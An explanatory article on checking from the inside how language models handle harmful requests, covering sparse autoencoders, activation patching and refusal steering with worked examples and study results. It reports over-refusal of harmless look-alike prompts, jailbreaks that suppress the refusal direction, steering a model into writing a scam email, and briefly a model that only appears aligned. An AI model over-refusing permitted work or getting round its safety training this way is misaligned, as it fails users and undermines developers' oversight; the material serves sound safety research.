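# Checking inside a language model how it handles harmful inputs: sparse autoencoders, activation patching and circuit tracing

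## What would it mean to verify from the inside that harmful inputs are handled as intended?

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to decline some requests. A harmful input is a prompt that asks for help with something the developer has trained the model not to assist with, and a refusal is a reply that declines it. This training can fail when someone uses a jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a model comply with a request it would ordinarily refuse. It can also make a model over-refuse, or turn down harmless requests.

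Testers usually check all this from the outside, by sending prompts and counting refusals. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to study the computation between the prompt and the reply. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an "interpretability gap" between what models do and what anyone understands about how they do it. They argue that safety measures based on behaviour alone are not robust to sophisticated failures, such as a model that only appears to share its developer's aims. Checking how a model handles harmful inputs doesn't require closing that whole gap, but it does require a testable definition of "as intended", and that takes some knowledge of the model's internal workings.

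### Inside a transformer

Current language models are nearly all transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or special characters, and turns each token into a long list of numbers, its embedding. The embedding then passes through a stack of layers, and every layer changes it by adding something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total at each token the residual stream. For one token it is

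embedding + attention output 1 + MLP output 1 + attention output 2 + MLP output 2 + …

up to whatever depth one stops at.

Attention layers move information between tokens. Each of their components, called heads, reads from the stream at one token and writes to it at another. In a question about mixing two cleaning products, only attention can carry information about the first product to the position of the second. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work on one token position at a time, using many simple units called neurons. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final token into a score for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it and runs again. A refusal therefore begins as a high score for a word that opens refusals. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model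 from 2024, this word is very often "I", as in "I apologize".

Activations are the numbers a model computes at each layer for each token. Researchers with a copy of the model can record all of them and change any of them during a run, which is more access than neuroscientists get to a brain.

### How training produces refusals

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Most refusals come from a later stage. In its simplest version, supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with helpful answers. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the quantity that training minimises as

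α × (error on the refusals) + (1 − α) × (error on the helpful answers)

so that α sets how much weight the refusals get. Preference optimisation uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, a better and a worse one. Reinforcement learning has the model write its own replies and rewards the good ones.

The intended handling of harmful inputs has also changed over time, and can now be a partial, safe reply as well as a flat refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method that OpenAI adopted for GPT-5, in which the reward for a reply is its helpfulness multiplied by its safety, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A seriously unsafe reply gets no reward however helpful it is, while a general answer that leaves out the dangerous detail can still get a substantial one.

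All of these methods grade only what the model writes, so any internal computation that produces the right words satisfies them. Finding out which computation training produced requires studying the model itself. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found internal units for particular dangers, active mostly on ordinary pretraining-style text. These units feed into more general ones that respond to many kinds of harmful user requests. They hypothesize that the model learns concepts of harm during pretraining and that fine-tuning connects these concepts into a trigger for refusal.

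### Why nobody can simply read the activations off

Even with every number on record, looking for a single neuron that detects dangerous requests mostly fails, because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in very small networks. A feature here is a property of the input that the network stores as a direction in the space of activations.

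*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a small example to show that two features can fit in one dimension if both are rare. The features are "is in French" and "mentions a dog", each either 0 or 1, and the network stores them in a single number, h = French − dog. So h is 1 for a French text, −1 for a text that mentions a dog, and 0 for a text with neither feature. The scheme fails only when a French text mentions a dog, because the two features cancel and h is 0 again. If each feature appears independently in one text out of a hundred, that happens in one text out of ten thousand, and a decoder that treats positive and negative values separately recovers about 99% of the variation in each feature.

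With superposition, no single number in a model's activations has a single meaning. A linear decoder recovers only half of the variation in each feature, however rare the features are, so Shi and colleagues warn that a poor score for a linear readout does not prove that a feature is absent. Neurons can also respond to more than one feature without superposition. If two features are at right angles to each other but don't line up with the neurons, every neuron responds to both. In either case, anyone who wants to know whether a model represents harm first has to find the right direction among a great many that overlap.

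### Five claims to check

"Handled as intended" comes down to five claims, and each can fail in its own way:

1. The model represents the harm: something in its activations tracks the fact that the request is harmful.
2. That representation leads to the refusal or the safe reply.
3. The cause is the harm, and not a surface cue that tends to come with it, such as a keyword.
4. Harmless requests that look like harmful ones do not set off the same response.
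5. All of this still holds when someone rewords the request.

A model can represent a request as harmful and still comply with it. *HARC* (2026) finds that in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the directions for harmfulness and refusal are tightly coupled at middle depth and most weakly coupled in the late layers. It hypothesizes that some jailbreaks exploit this weaker coupling by suppressing refusal, whether or not the harmfulness signal remains.

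The evidence is mixed on whether models rely on surface cues when they refuse. Lindsey and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Haiku will write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or with ammonia, but not for using them together, which gives off a toxic gas. Neither word alone can explain that pattern. But Xue and colleagues found that refusal can spread to harmless wording. They took harmful requests from a training set and removed the harmful part, so that a question about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it legally. Before safety training, an uncensored version of Llama 3 refused 3.6% of these harmless requests. After fine-tuning on refusals alone (α = 1), it refused all of them. With most of the weight on helpful answers (α = 0.2), it still refused 71%, and 45% when the harmless requests were rephrased to only loosely resemble the originals.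 The model had learned to associate refusal with the harmless wording as well as the harmful part. Stock refusal phrases may be partly responsible. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) finds that including them in the training data encourages reliance on superficial cues, and that training only on the reasons for refusing reduces false refusals.

XSTest is a standard test for safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) describes it as 250 such prompts plus 200 unsafe prompts. A typical safe prompt of this kind, from the test suite *aiXamine* (2025), is a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. Wording can also affect whether a model refuses. Yuan and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 two requests for the same technical details about igniting pyrotechnic material, and the model answered the neutrally phrased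 one in full but refused the one that sounded more malicious.

### Two models with the same replies

Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models compares two similar requests. The first asks which common household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined. Most people who send it are curious or want to stay safe, so the company thinks it is probably fine for the model to answer. The second asks for detailed step-by-step instructions for making dangerous gases at home. The model should be more hesitant there, because the request is about creating a danger rather than spotting one.

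Suppose two models both answer the first request and refuse the second, in identical words. Model A's refusal depends on a representation of what the reply would enable someone to do, while model B's depends on the phrase "step-by-step instructions" appearing near the names of chemicals. Nobody could tell the models apart from these replies, but they would respond differently to other requests. Model B would refuse to give step-by-step instructions for airing a room after a spill of cleaning products, and it would comply with a request to make the gas if the request lacked that phrase.

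A tester who thinks of those further prompts will find the problem in model B without examining its internals. Output tests give the most direct evidence of how a model handles look-alikes and rewording. But they don't show why the model responds as it does, and they cover only the prompts that somebody tried. The cue in model B is easy to guess because it is an English phrase, but a model may learn a cue in training that a person wouldn't think to vary.

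Real models can perform about equally on a test of harmful prompts and still differ inside. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compares versions of the same base models trained in several ways, including plain supervised fine-tuning and training in which written reasoning about safety precedes each decision. With Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, attacks using 2,000 adversarial harmful prompts succeeded 35.3% of the time against the plain version and 36.6% against the reasoning version. But the refusal direction, computed as the average difference in activations between harmful and harmless prompts, was strongest in layers 22 to 30 of the plain version, while in the reasoning version it strengthened gradually across all the layers. A second output test did reveal a difference. The plain version refused 62.4% of the harmless prompts in XSTest that resemble harmful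 ones, while the reasoning version refused 24.0%.

In extreme cases, more testing cannot help. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) constructs two small networks, one with loops and one a simple chain, whose outputs at a fixed delay follow exactly the same law. An interior unit behaves differently in the two networks, but no number of trials that set the input and read the output at that delay can distinguish them. Safety-trained language models are rarely equivalent in this strict sense, and the practical worry for them is that a prompt nobody tried would reveal a difference.

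*Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (2026) grants that mechanistic analysis can support strong claims about causes within a system, but argues that its findings are hard to turn into descriptions of behaviour that hold in other settings. That seems right, and it is a reason to run both mechanistic and behavioural tests on the same model.

### A feature that fires and a feature that matters

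Suppose a researcher finds a direction whose value is high on harmful requests and low on harmless ones. This is correlational evidence that P(refusal | h) differs from P(refusal), where h is the activation. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal as their worked example and conclude from such a result only that one can decode refusal from that layer. The result doesn't show that the layer computes refusal, because another concept encoded earlier might drive both the activation and the refusal. Model B could well contain a direction for harm that has a high value on every harmful request but plays no part in the refusal.

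To get causal evidence, the researcher sets the activation to a chosen value h′, lets the rest of the run proceed normally, and compares P(refusal | do(h := h′)) with the usual refusal rate. The "do" means that the researcher imposed the value. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) added a refusal direction to the residual stream while models processed 100 harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse. One refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous.

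This is good evidence of what the direction can do when researchers manipulate it. Joshi and colleagues would not accept it as proof that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will carry over to new jailbreaks. It is even harder to establish what change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it failed to refuse. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) distinguishes four findings, "present", "attributed", "perturbable" and "causally used", and warns that none implies the next. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) is about the last of these, and distinguishes steering a model with a feature from the model's own use of it.

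### Three tools

Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, sort the field's methods into four groups: those that only observe activations, those that split activations into separate features, those that intervene on activations to test causes, and those that map chains of causes through the network. Sparse autoencoders split activations, activation patching intervenes on them, and circuit tracing maps chains of causes.

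A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a weighted sum of a few learned directions, which people label by looking at the text that activates each one. It can help show whether the model represents the harm in a prompt. Comparing the directions active on harmful prompts with those active on harmless look-alikes also gives a first, correlational hint about whether the model is responding to surface cues.

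Activation patching copies an activation from a model's run on one prompt into its run on another and measures how much the output changes. It tests whether a representation leads to a refusal, and when the two prompts differ only in harmfulness, it also helps rule out a keyword as the cause.

Circuit tracing replaces a model's MLP layers with a sparser, more readable substitute and maps how its parts influence one another and the reply on a single prompt. Researchers can use the map to identify a possible route to the refusal, starting from either the harm or a surface cue, but they then have to confirm it by intervening in the original model.

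Look-alikes and rewording involve many prompts, so researchers can address them with any of the three tools only by repeating the analysis across the variants and finding the same result each time.

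## How does a sparse autoencoder show which features respond to harmful inputs?

A refusal direction computed from labelled prompts reveals little about what else the model represents. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns thousands or millions of features from unlabelled text, each with a direction and a value on each token. Researchers then search these features for ones that respond to harmful inputs.

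### What the network computes

Take x, the activation at one token, as a list of n numbers. The first half of an SAE, the encoder, turns x into values for m features, where m is usually several times n or more:

f_i = ReLU(w_i · x + b_i)

Here w_i holds n learned weights for feature i, and b_i is a learned offset. The product w_i · x multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. ReLU, the activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero, and in a trained SAE it leaves most features at exactly zero on any one token. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

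x̂ = c + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + f_m d_m

where d_i is the direction of feature i and c is another learned offset. The reconstruction error is x − x̂, the part of the activation that the features leave unexplained.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized model, by minimising the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f_1‖d_1‖ + f_2‖d_2‖ + … + f_m‖d_m‖)

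over a large body of text. The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared length of the error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which charges for every active feature in proportion to its value, at a price set by λ. It includes the length of each direction, ‖d_i‖, because training could otherwise dodge the charge by shrinking the values and lengthening the directions to match.

Sparsity is meant to make the features readable, because if only a few can be active at once, each has to account for something that recurs in the text. But the training loss doesn't directly reward features for being meaningful, and Templeton and colleagues describe it as only a proxy for the interpretability they wanted.

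### A worked example

Suppose an activation has only three numbers and the SAE has four features, labelled "weapons", "instructions", "in French" and "mentions a dog". The last two share the third number and point in opposite directions along it. To keep the arithmetic short, let the encoder weights equal the directions, let every b_i be −0.5, and let c be zero. For the activation x = (3.2, 0.4, −1.5), the encoder gives:

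| Feature | Direction | Before ReLU | Feature value |
|---|---|---|---|
| weapons | (1, 0, 0) | 3.2 − 0.5 = 2.7 | 2.7 |
| instructions | (0, 1, 0) | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 | 0 |
| in French | (0, 0, 1) | −1.5 − 0.5 = −2.0 | 0 |
| mentions a dog | (0, 0, −1) | 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0 | 1.0 |

The decoder computes 2.7 × (1, 0, 0) + 1.0 × (0, 0, −1), so the reconstruction is (2.7, 0, −1.0) and the error is (0.5, 0.4, −0.5). The squared length of the error is 0.66, about 5% of the activation's squared length of 12.65. With λ at 0.1, the penalty adds 0.37, so the total loss is 1.03.

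The offset has lowered both active features by 0.5. The weak trace of "instructions" fell below the cut-off, so it remains only in the error. Anyone who reads the list of active features sees weapons and a dog, but no sign that the text asks for instructions. The model's later layers still receive the full activation and can use that trace.

Newer designs avoid shaving down the feature values. In a JumpReLU SAE, each feature has a learned threshold and keeps its full value when it exceeds that threshold. With thresholds of 0.5 and no offsets, the toy features have values of 3.2 and 1.5, and the error shrinks to (0, 0.4, 0). A top-k SAE keeps the k largest values on every token and sets the rest to zero, so with k = 1 it would keep "weapons" and drop the dog feature. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses JumpReLU for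 Alibaba's Qwen3 models, partly because it lets the number of active features vary from token to token. The paper's sparsity penalty counts active features regardless of their size.

### Getting from millions of features to a shortlist

To find harm features, researchers usually start with a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones that are otherwise as similar as possible. They run both sets through the model and the SAE, then record how often each feature fires (has a value above zero) in each set and how strongly it fires when it does. A feature that fires on 90 of 100 harmful prompts and 5 of 100 harmless ones is a candidate. A feature that fires on all 200 probably tracks something the two sets share, such as the question format.

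The harmless set matters because the most active features on a single prompt often concern syntax, punctuation or particular words, as Templeton et al. found. They got better results by keeping only features active on every prompt about a topic and inactive on a contrasting set. He et al. looked at the reply instead. They paired one harmful request with a refusal, kept the features active on at least five tokens of the refusal, and tested each one. This kind of search finds features connected with refusing, which may differ from the features that respond to harm.

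A strongly active feature can still have little influence on the reply. Templeton and colleagues therefore also ranked features by attribution, an estimate of how much each one pushes the model towards one next token over another:

attribution of feature i = f_i × (d_i · g)

where g is the gradient, which records how the gap between the two tokens' scores changes as each number in the activation changes. Suppose that in the toy example the two tokens are the first word of a refusal and the first word of a helpful answer, and g is (0.2, 0, −1). "Weapons" gets 2.7 × 0.2 = 0.54 and "mentions a dog" gets 1.0 × 1 = 1.0. The weapons feature is the more active of the two, but the dog is doing more to produce the refusal, which is the sort of surface cue a safety researcher would want to catch.

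In a real model, the most active features can differ greatly from those that most influence the answer. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet to complete a sentence about the capital of the state where the basketball player Kobe Bryant played. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten that changed the answer most when the researchers switched them off. Attribution, a linear estimate of each feature's effect on the answer, did better, with eight of its top ten features in that group. The feature for California, an obvious intermediate step to the answer "Sacramento", ranked 97th by activity. The researchers call the example somewhat cherry-picked, but it is a good reason to check features' influence as well as their activity.

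Both rankings also leave out inactive features. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) studies safety features that stay off when a harmful prompt should activate them, and what keeps them off. Its method scores each feature by how well the feature's encoder weights match the activation, how strongly the feature is suppressed, and how much it matters for safety. The resulting ranking could be more useful for jailbreaks, since a list of active features won't include those a jailbreak has suppressed.

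### How features get their labels

Researchers then work out what each shortlisted feature responds to. The standard method is to collect the texts that activate it most, often the top 20, and have a person or another language model describe what those texts have in common. This description is a hypothesis, which researchers then test on prompts that weren't used to form it.

Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rate about 1,000 activations for each of four features on a scale from 0, where the feature has nothing to do with the text, to 3, where it cleanly identifies the text. Strong activations matched the features' labels well, and weak ones matched less well. These ratings measure specificity, which is whether the concept is present when the feature fires. The researchers had more trouble measuring the reverse, whether the feature fires whenever the concept is present.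 The reverse matters at least as much for harmful inputs, because a weapons feature could fire only on text about weapons and still miss half the requests for them.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, grades the evidence for a feature's label. The evidence is weak if it consists only of selected examples that activate the feature. It is moderate if the label predicts whether the feature will activate on new examples, both ones that fit the label and ones that don't. Stronger evidence requires testing the label on hard negatives, which resemble the concept but don't belong to it, and deliberately searching for counterexamples. For a feature labelled "requests to make weapons", hard negatives could include a question about an arms treaty or a recipe request phrased like a request to make a weapon.

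Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) has a good example of what happens without them. It concerns features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that came from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE used in circuit tracing, but people read and label such features in the same way. The public display of top examples drew on an open-source dataset, and it made a few of the features look as if they were specifically about making bombs. The team then wrote a more varied set of prompts by hand. These are some of the results for one feature, as a percentage of the highest value in the public display:

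| Text | Feature value |
|---|---|
| A username containing "bombayrocks" | 114.9% |
| A question about what "bomb" means in slang | 113.5% |
| A fire emoji and a bomb emoji | 96.3% |
| The start of a Python class named "Bomb" | 90.2% |
| The phrase "How to make a bomb" | 89.3% |

The feature responds to "bomb" in almost any form, including in a username that probably refers to a city. An alarm based on it would also flag text from programmers. Misreading the feature could distort an explanation of a refusal too. Someone who saw it fire on a dangerous request might conclude that the model had detected an attempt to build a bomb, when the feature may have responded only to the word.

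A second feature, for harmful requests, was harder to characterize. No short prompt activated it as strongly as the top examples in the display. A direct question about how to make a bomb reached 78.8%. A phrase that described harmful content but requested nothing reached 70.3%, slightly more than a question about making a chemical weapon (67.6%). "Harmful request" is therefore a fair but loose description of what activates the feature.

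The feature was the same in both readings, but the first set of examples was too narrow to show whether it responded to "making bombs" or to "bombs" in general. A longer list from the same dataset might not have helped. Anthropic advises readers of such displays to ask what kinds of text the dataset lacks and to try their own prompts.

### The Claude 3 Sonnet study

A May 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet drew wide attention to features for dangerous content. Earlier work at Anthropic had used a one-layer model, and it was unclear whether the method would work on a commercial one. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the residual stream at the model's middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest SAE, about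 65% of the features were "dead", meaning they never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

The live features included ones for developing biological weapons, scam emails, security holes in code, deception and secrecy. Another responded to harm in general, including drugs, credit-card theft, slurs and violence. In one prompt, a user asked how to synthesise an illegal drug. Once the model's reply had reached "I", this general feature had the highest attribution of any feature for the next word, "cannot". This is early evidence of a link between a representation of harm and a refusal, but it comes from one prompt and a linear estimate of the feature's effect.

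The researchers also steered the model by fixing a feature at a chosen value. Claude 3 Sonnet ordinarily refused when asked for an email requesting money. It wrote the scam email when the researchers set the scam-email feature to ten times the highest value observed on ordinary text. So the feature can affect what the model writes, but the test doesn't show what the feature does at the values it takes without intervention.

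Templeton and colleagues warned against reading much into the existence of these features. A model trained on many stories about crime and betrayal will represent both, and they noted that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. They were more interested in when the features activate. They also wrote that their work had not shown any of the features to be useful for safety, only that many seemed plausibly useful.

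### Newer feature sets

Claude 3 Sonnet is a proprietary model, so outsiders could not repeat the work on it. Several developers have since built SAEs for models that anyone can download. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) covers the Gemma 3 family with both SAEs and transcoders. It includes tools for the chat versions, which Google DeepMind intends for studying jailbreaks and refusal mechanisms among other things, and one of its showcase features seems to represent online scams and fraudulent emails. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, offers searchable pages for more than 64 million of them across ten Gemma 3 models. Qwen-Scope (2026) covers Alibaba's Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, and He and colleagues added their own set, Qwen3-Instruct SAE, in the same year. They compare the three as follows:

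| Feature set | Models | Activations covered | Features per SAE | Activation function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 | residual stream, attention, MLP | 16,000 to 256,000 | JumpReLU |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3, Qwen3.5 | residual stream | 32,000 to 80,000 | top-k |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3, chat versions | residual stream, attention, MLP | 16,000 or 65,000 | JumpReLU |

For work on refusals, the important difference is between base models and chat versions, because most refusals come from the training that turns one into the other. He and colleagues give this as a reason for their own set of SAEs, since Qwen-Scope uses the base versions of Qwen3. The text used to train the SAE also matters. He and colleagues used FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages that probably contains few harmful requests or refusals. In Claude 3 Sonnet, whether a concept got its own feature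 depended closely on how often it appeared in the training text, so a rare kind of harm may have no feature of its own.

### Turning up a refusal feature

If a feature stands for refusal, amplifying it should make a model refuse more harmful requests without changing its other behaviour. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on Phi-3 Mini, a small open model from Microsoft. They trained a top-k SAE on the residual stream after the sixth layer, with 24,576 features, 32 of which could be active per token. They asked the model for a manual on making a petrol bomb and recorded which features were active during its refusal. Fewer than 100 were active on two or more tokens. They amplified these candidates on a sample of 250 test prompts and picked the feature that most consistently increased refusals of harmful prompts.

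To steer, they fixed the feature at 10 or 12 at every token and left the other features as they were. They also added the reconstruction error back in, which amounts to

x′ = x + (v − f_i) d_i

where v is the chosen value. In the toy example, raising "instructions" from 0 to 2 would turn (3.2, 0.4, −1.5) into (3.2, 2.4, −1.5). Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend edits of this kind, because replacing x with an edited reconstruction would throw away the error and mix that damage with the effect of the feature.

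The tests included WildGuard, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts, many written to mislead a model, and Crescendo, a jailbreak that builds up to a harmful request over several turns. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K is a set of school maths problems. For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues tried a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, which told the model to consider safety before it answered.

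| | Harmful prompts refused (WildGuard) | Crescendo success rate | Harmless prompts refused (WildGuard) | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.3% | 55.9% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| System prompt | 69.5% | 29.4% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Feature at 10 | 90.7% | 42.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature at 12 | 96.0% | 32.6% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

The feature was found from one refusal about one weapon, but it made the model more resistant to jailbreaks and worked across many kinds of harm. However, at the higher setting, the model refused two thirds of the harmless prompts and solved fewer than half as many maths problems as before. The system prompt worked better than the feature against Crescendo, with almost no loss of accuracy, but it helped much less with the harmful prompts in WildGuard.

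O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the steered model's benchmark answers, so over-refusal does not explain its lower test scores. The model was attempting the questions and getting them wrong. On MMLU, it also chose answer C far more often than any other.

### What the cost implies about the label

The drop in accuracy seems to come largely from holding any feature at a high value on every token, including the many where it would normally be zero. When O'Brien and colleagues amplified a feature for Western philosophy in the same SAE, accuracy fell even further in some cases, though philosophy has no obvious connection with safety or school maths. This result counts against another possibility they raise, that refusal and general ability are entangled, so that the same feature contributes to both.

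That weakens the claim that refusal in particular is linked to reasoning, but the label "refusal feature" can still mislead. It means only that turning this feature up to 10 or 12 makes refusals more likely. The same intervention also changes the model's answers about arithmetic, and the result doesn't establish what the feature contributes when the model refuses without the intervention. O'Brien and colleagues say a feature mediates a behaviour if intervening on it reliably changes that behaviour, and they allow that the feature may well have other meanings.

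The trade-off also appears in models other than Phi-3 Mini. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering raised refusals of WildGuard's harmful prompts from 59.8% to 80.0% but lowered the MMLU score from 68.0% to 59.1%. He and colleagues found a similar trade-off in Qwen3-4B, where steering with a refusal feature raised refusals of XSTest's harmful prompts from 68.5% to 95.0%, and of the safe prompts that resemble them from 3.2% to 51.6%. When they steered with a random feature as a control, refusals of the harmful prompts fell to 2.3%. The choice of feature clearly matters, although the comparison probably favoured the refusal feature because it had already been selected as the best of several candidates. The strength of steering matters too, since refusals of harmful prompts fell to nearly zero when they pushed the refusal feature past its best setting. They attributed this drop to general disruption of the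 model.

*REINS* (2026) reports that earlier SAE steering methods were either too weak against harmful requests in complicated wrappers, or looked safe only because the model's output had collapsed. Its method turns down features for harmful continuations and turns up features for refusal, and it largely preserved the models' general capabilities. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, found that no single feature acted as a switch for refusal, and that using an ordinary refusal direction to add refusals did less damage than using SAE features.

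It would help to know in advance which features will cause side effects when steered. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) studied 300 features in each of four models, the largest of them Llama-3.1-8B. For each feature, Duan added a fixed amount of its direction at the last token of many texts and measured two side effects. One was instability, where the same addition changes the model's next-token scores differently in different texts. The other was collateral spread, the number of features in a later layer that also changed.

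There is a simple reason to expect some warning. For a small push of size α, the change in a later feature j is roughly

α × (s_j · d_i)

where s_j records how sensitive feature j is to each number in the activation. A direction that lines up with many of these sensitivities will disturb many features. Duan therefore tried to predict the side effects from statistics that require no steering, such as how closely other features' directions crowd around this one, which features tend to fire together with it, and how directly it affects the next-token scores. The rank correlation between the predicted and the measured number of disturbed features ranged from 0.38 in Gemma-2-2B to 0.63 in Llama-3.1-8B, where 1 would be a perfect ordering.

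The best single predictor and the benefit of using the method both varied between models. In Llama-3.1-8B, features that the method picked as clean caused about a quarter less collateral change, relative to the size of their effect, than those it picked as messy, but they were not significantly more stable. In GPT-2-small, they were better on both measures. Duan tested the method on Wikipedia text, using features chosen without regard to refusal, and disturbing a feature does not necessarily cause a wrong answer in a maths test. A developer could use such a score to decide which refusal features to try first, but would still have to run the benchmarks afterwards.

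## How does activation patching test which parts of a model cause a refusal?

In activation patching, researchers copy an activation from the model's run on a harmful prompt into its run on a harmless one, or the reverse. The model computed that activation itself, whereas researchers who steer with a refusal feature choose the feature's value, and a high value can disrupt the model's arithmetic as well as change its refusals.

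### Copying one activation

The method needs a matched pair, two prompts that differ only in the property under test. One might ask how to make a bomb from everyday items, and the other how to make a model from everyday items. They should have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one prompt has a counterpart in the other. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure as three runs. For a refusal, these would be:

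1. Run the model on the harmful prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on the harmless prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the harmless prompt again, but overwrite one activation with its stored counterpart from the harmful prompt. Let the later layers compute as usual, and record the output.

If the model leans towards refusing in the third run but didn't in the second, the copied activation carries something that helps to cause refusals. The copied activation can be the whole residual stream at one layer and token, the output of one attention head or MLP layer, or a single neuron or SAE feature. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) advise patching large pieces first and then smaller ones.

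Setting a component's activation to zero is a simpler test, but it also erases information unrelated to harm, such as the prompt's language and the fact that it is a question. Copying the activation from a matched prompt changes only what differs between the two prompts, and tends to keep the model closer to its usual activations. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) warns that breaking a behaviour by pushing a model far from these reveals little about the circuit behind it.

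### Measuring the change

The usual measure for patching is the difference between two next-token scores, or logits:

LD = logit(first token of a refusal) − logit(first token of a helpful answer)

A positive logit difference favours refusing. To compare results across prompts, researchers divide the change by the gap between the two unpatched runs:

effect = (LD patched − LD harmless) / (LD harmful − LD harmless)

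An effect of 0 means that the patch didn't change the logit difference between refusing and complying, and 1 means that it raised the difference on the harmless prompt to its value on the harmful one. Suppose the logit difference is 4 on the harmful prompt, −2 on the harmless one and 1 on the harmless one after patching. The effect is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, so the patch moved the logit difference halfway from its harmless value to its harmful one.

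Other measures would score the same patch differently. If only those two tokens are plausible, the probability of starting a refusal is 12% on the harmless prompt, 98% on the harmful one and 73% after patching. The patch therefore closed 71% of the gap in probability. If the researcher only checks which token ranks first, the patch counts as fully effective, because the model now opens with a refusal.

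Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference to other metrics. Each component adds something to the residual stream, and the same addition changes the logit difference by roughly the same amount whatever the other components add. But adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Zhang and Nanda also recommend the logit difference, partly because measuring probabilities can miss components that work against the answer.

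This measure can also show an effect when a patch merely damages the model. If the model no longer prefers either token, the logit difference in the example goes from −2 to 0, and the formula gives an effect of one third, although nothing has made the model more inclined to refuse. Looking at the two logits separately usually reveals the problem.

### Patching in both directions

Copying a harmful activation into the harmless run tests whether it is sufficient to bring about a refusal. Copying a harmless activation into the harmful run tests whether the original one was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that these tests are not mirror images of each other. Take two heads, A and B, that are both active on the harmful prompt and inactive on the harmless one:

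| How refusal works | Harmful activation copied into harmless run | Harmless activation copied into harmful run |
|---|---|---|
| It needs both A and B | Neither head alone causes a refusal | Either head alone stops the refusal |
| A or B is enough | Either head alone causes a refusal | Neither head alone stops the refusal |

A researcher who patches one head at a time in only one direction could therefore miss both of them.

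A test of sufficiency can also overstate a late component's role in causing a refusal. The activation copied from a late layer already contains the results of earlier layers' processing of the harmful prompt, so patching it might produce a full refusal even if the model detected the harm many layers earlier.

### Backup components

Sometimes a component contributes little until another one is disabled. The standard example comes from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, on a task where it must finish "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Certain heads copy the right name to the output, and when researchers ablate one of them, a backup head takes over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that backups compensate for about 70% of the loss. Under ablation, a head that normally adds 2 to the logit difference would then appear to add only 0.6.

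Backups also turn up in refusals. Li, Zhang and colleagues (*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, 2026) looked for neurons that cause refusals of harmful text in ten vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. They first used linear probes, simple classifiers trained on activations, to cut about a million candidates per model to about 2,000. They then replaced a candidate's activation on harmful requests with its average on safe ones, and measured the fall in the total probability of tokens that begin stock refusals. After confirming a set of neurons, they held them at their safe averages and repeated the whole search, for up to three rounds.

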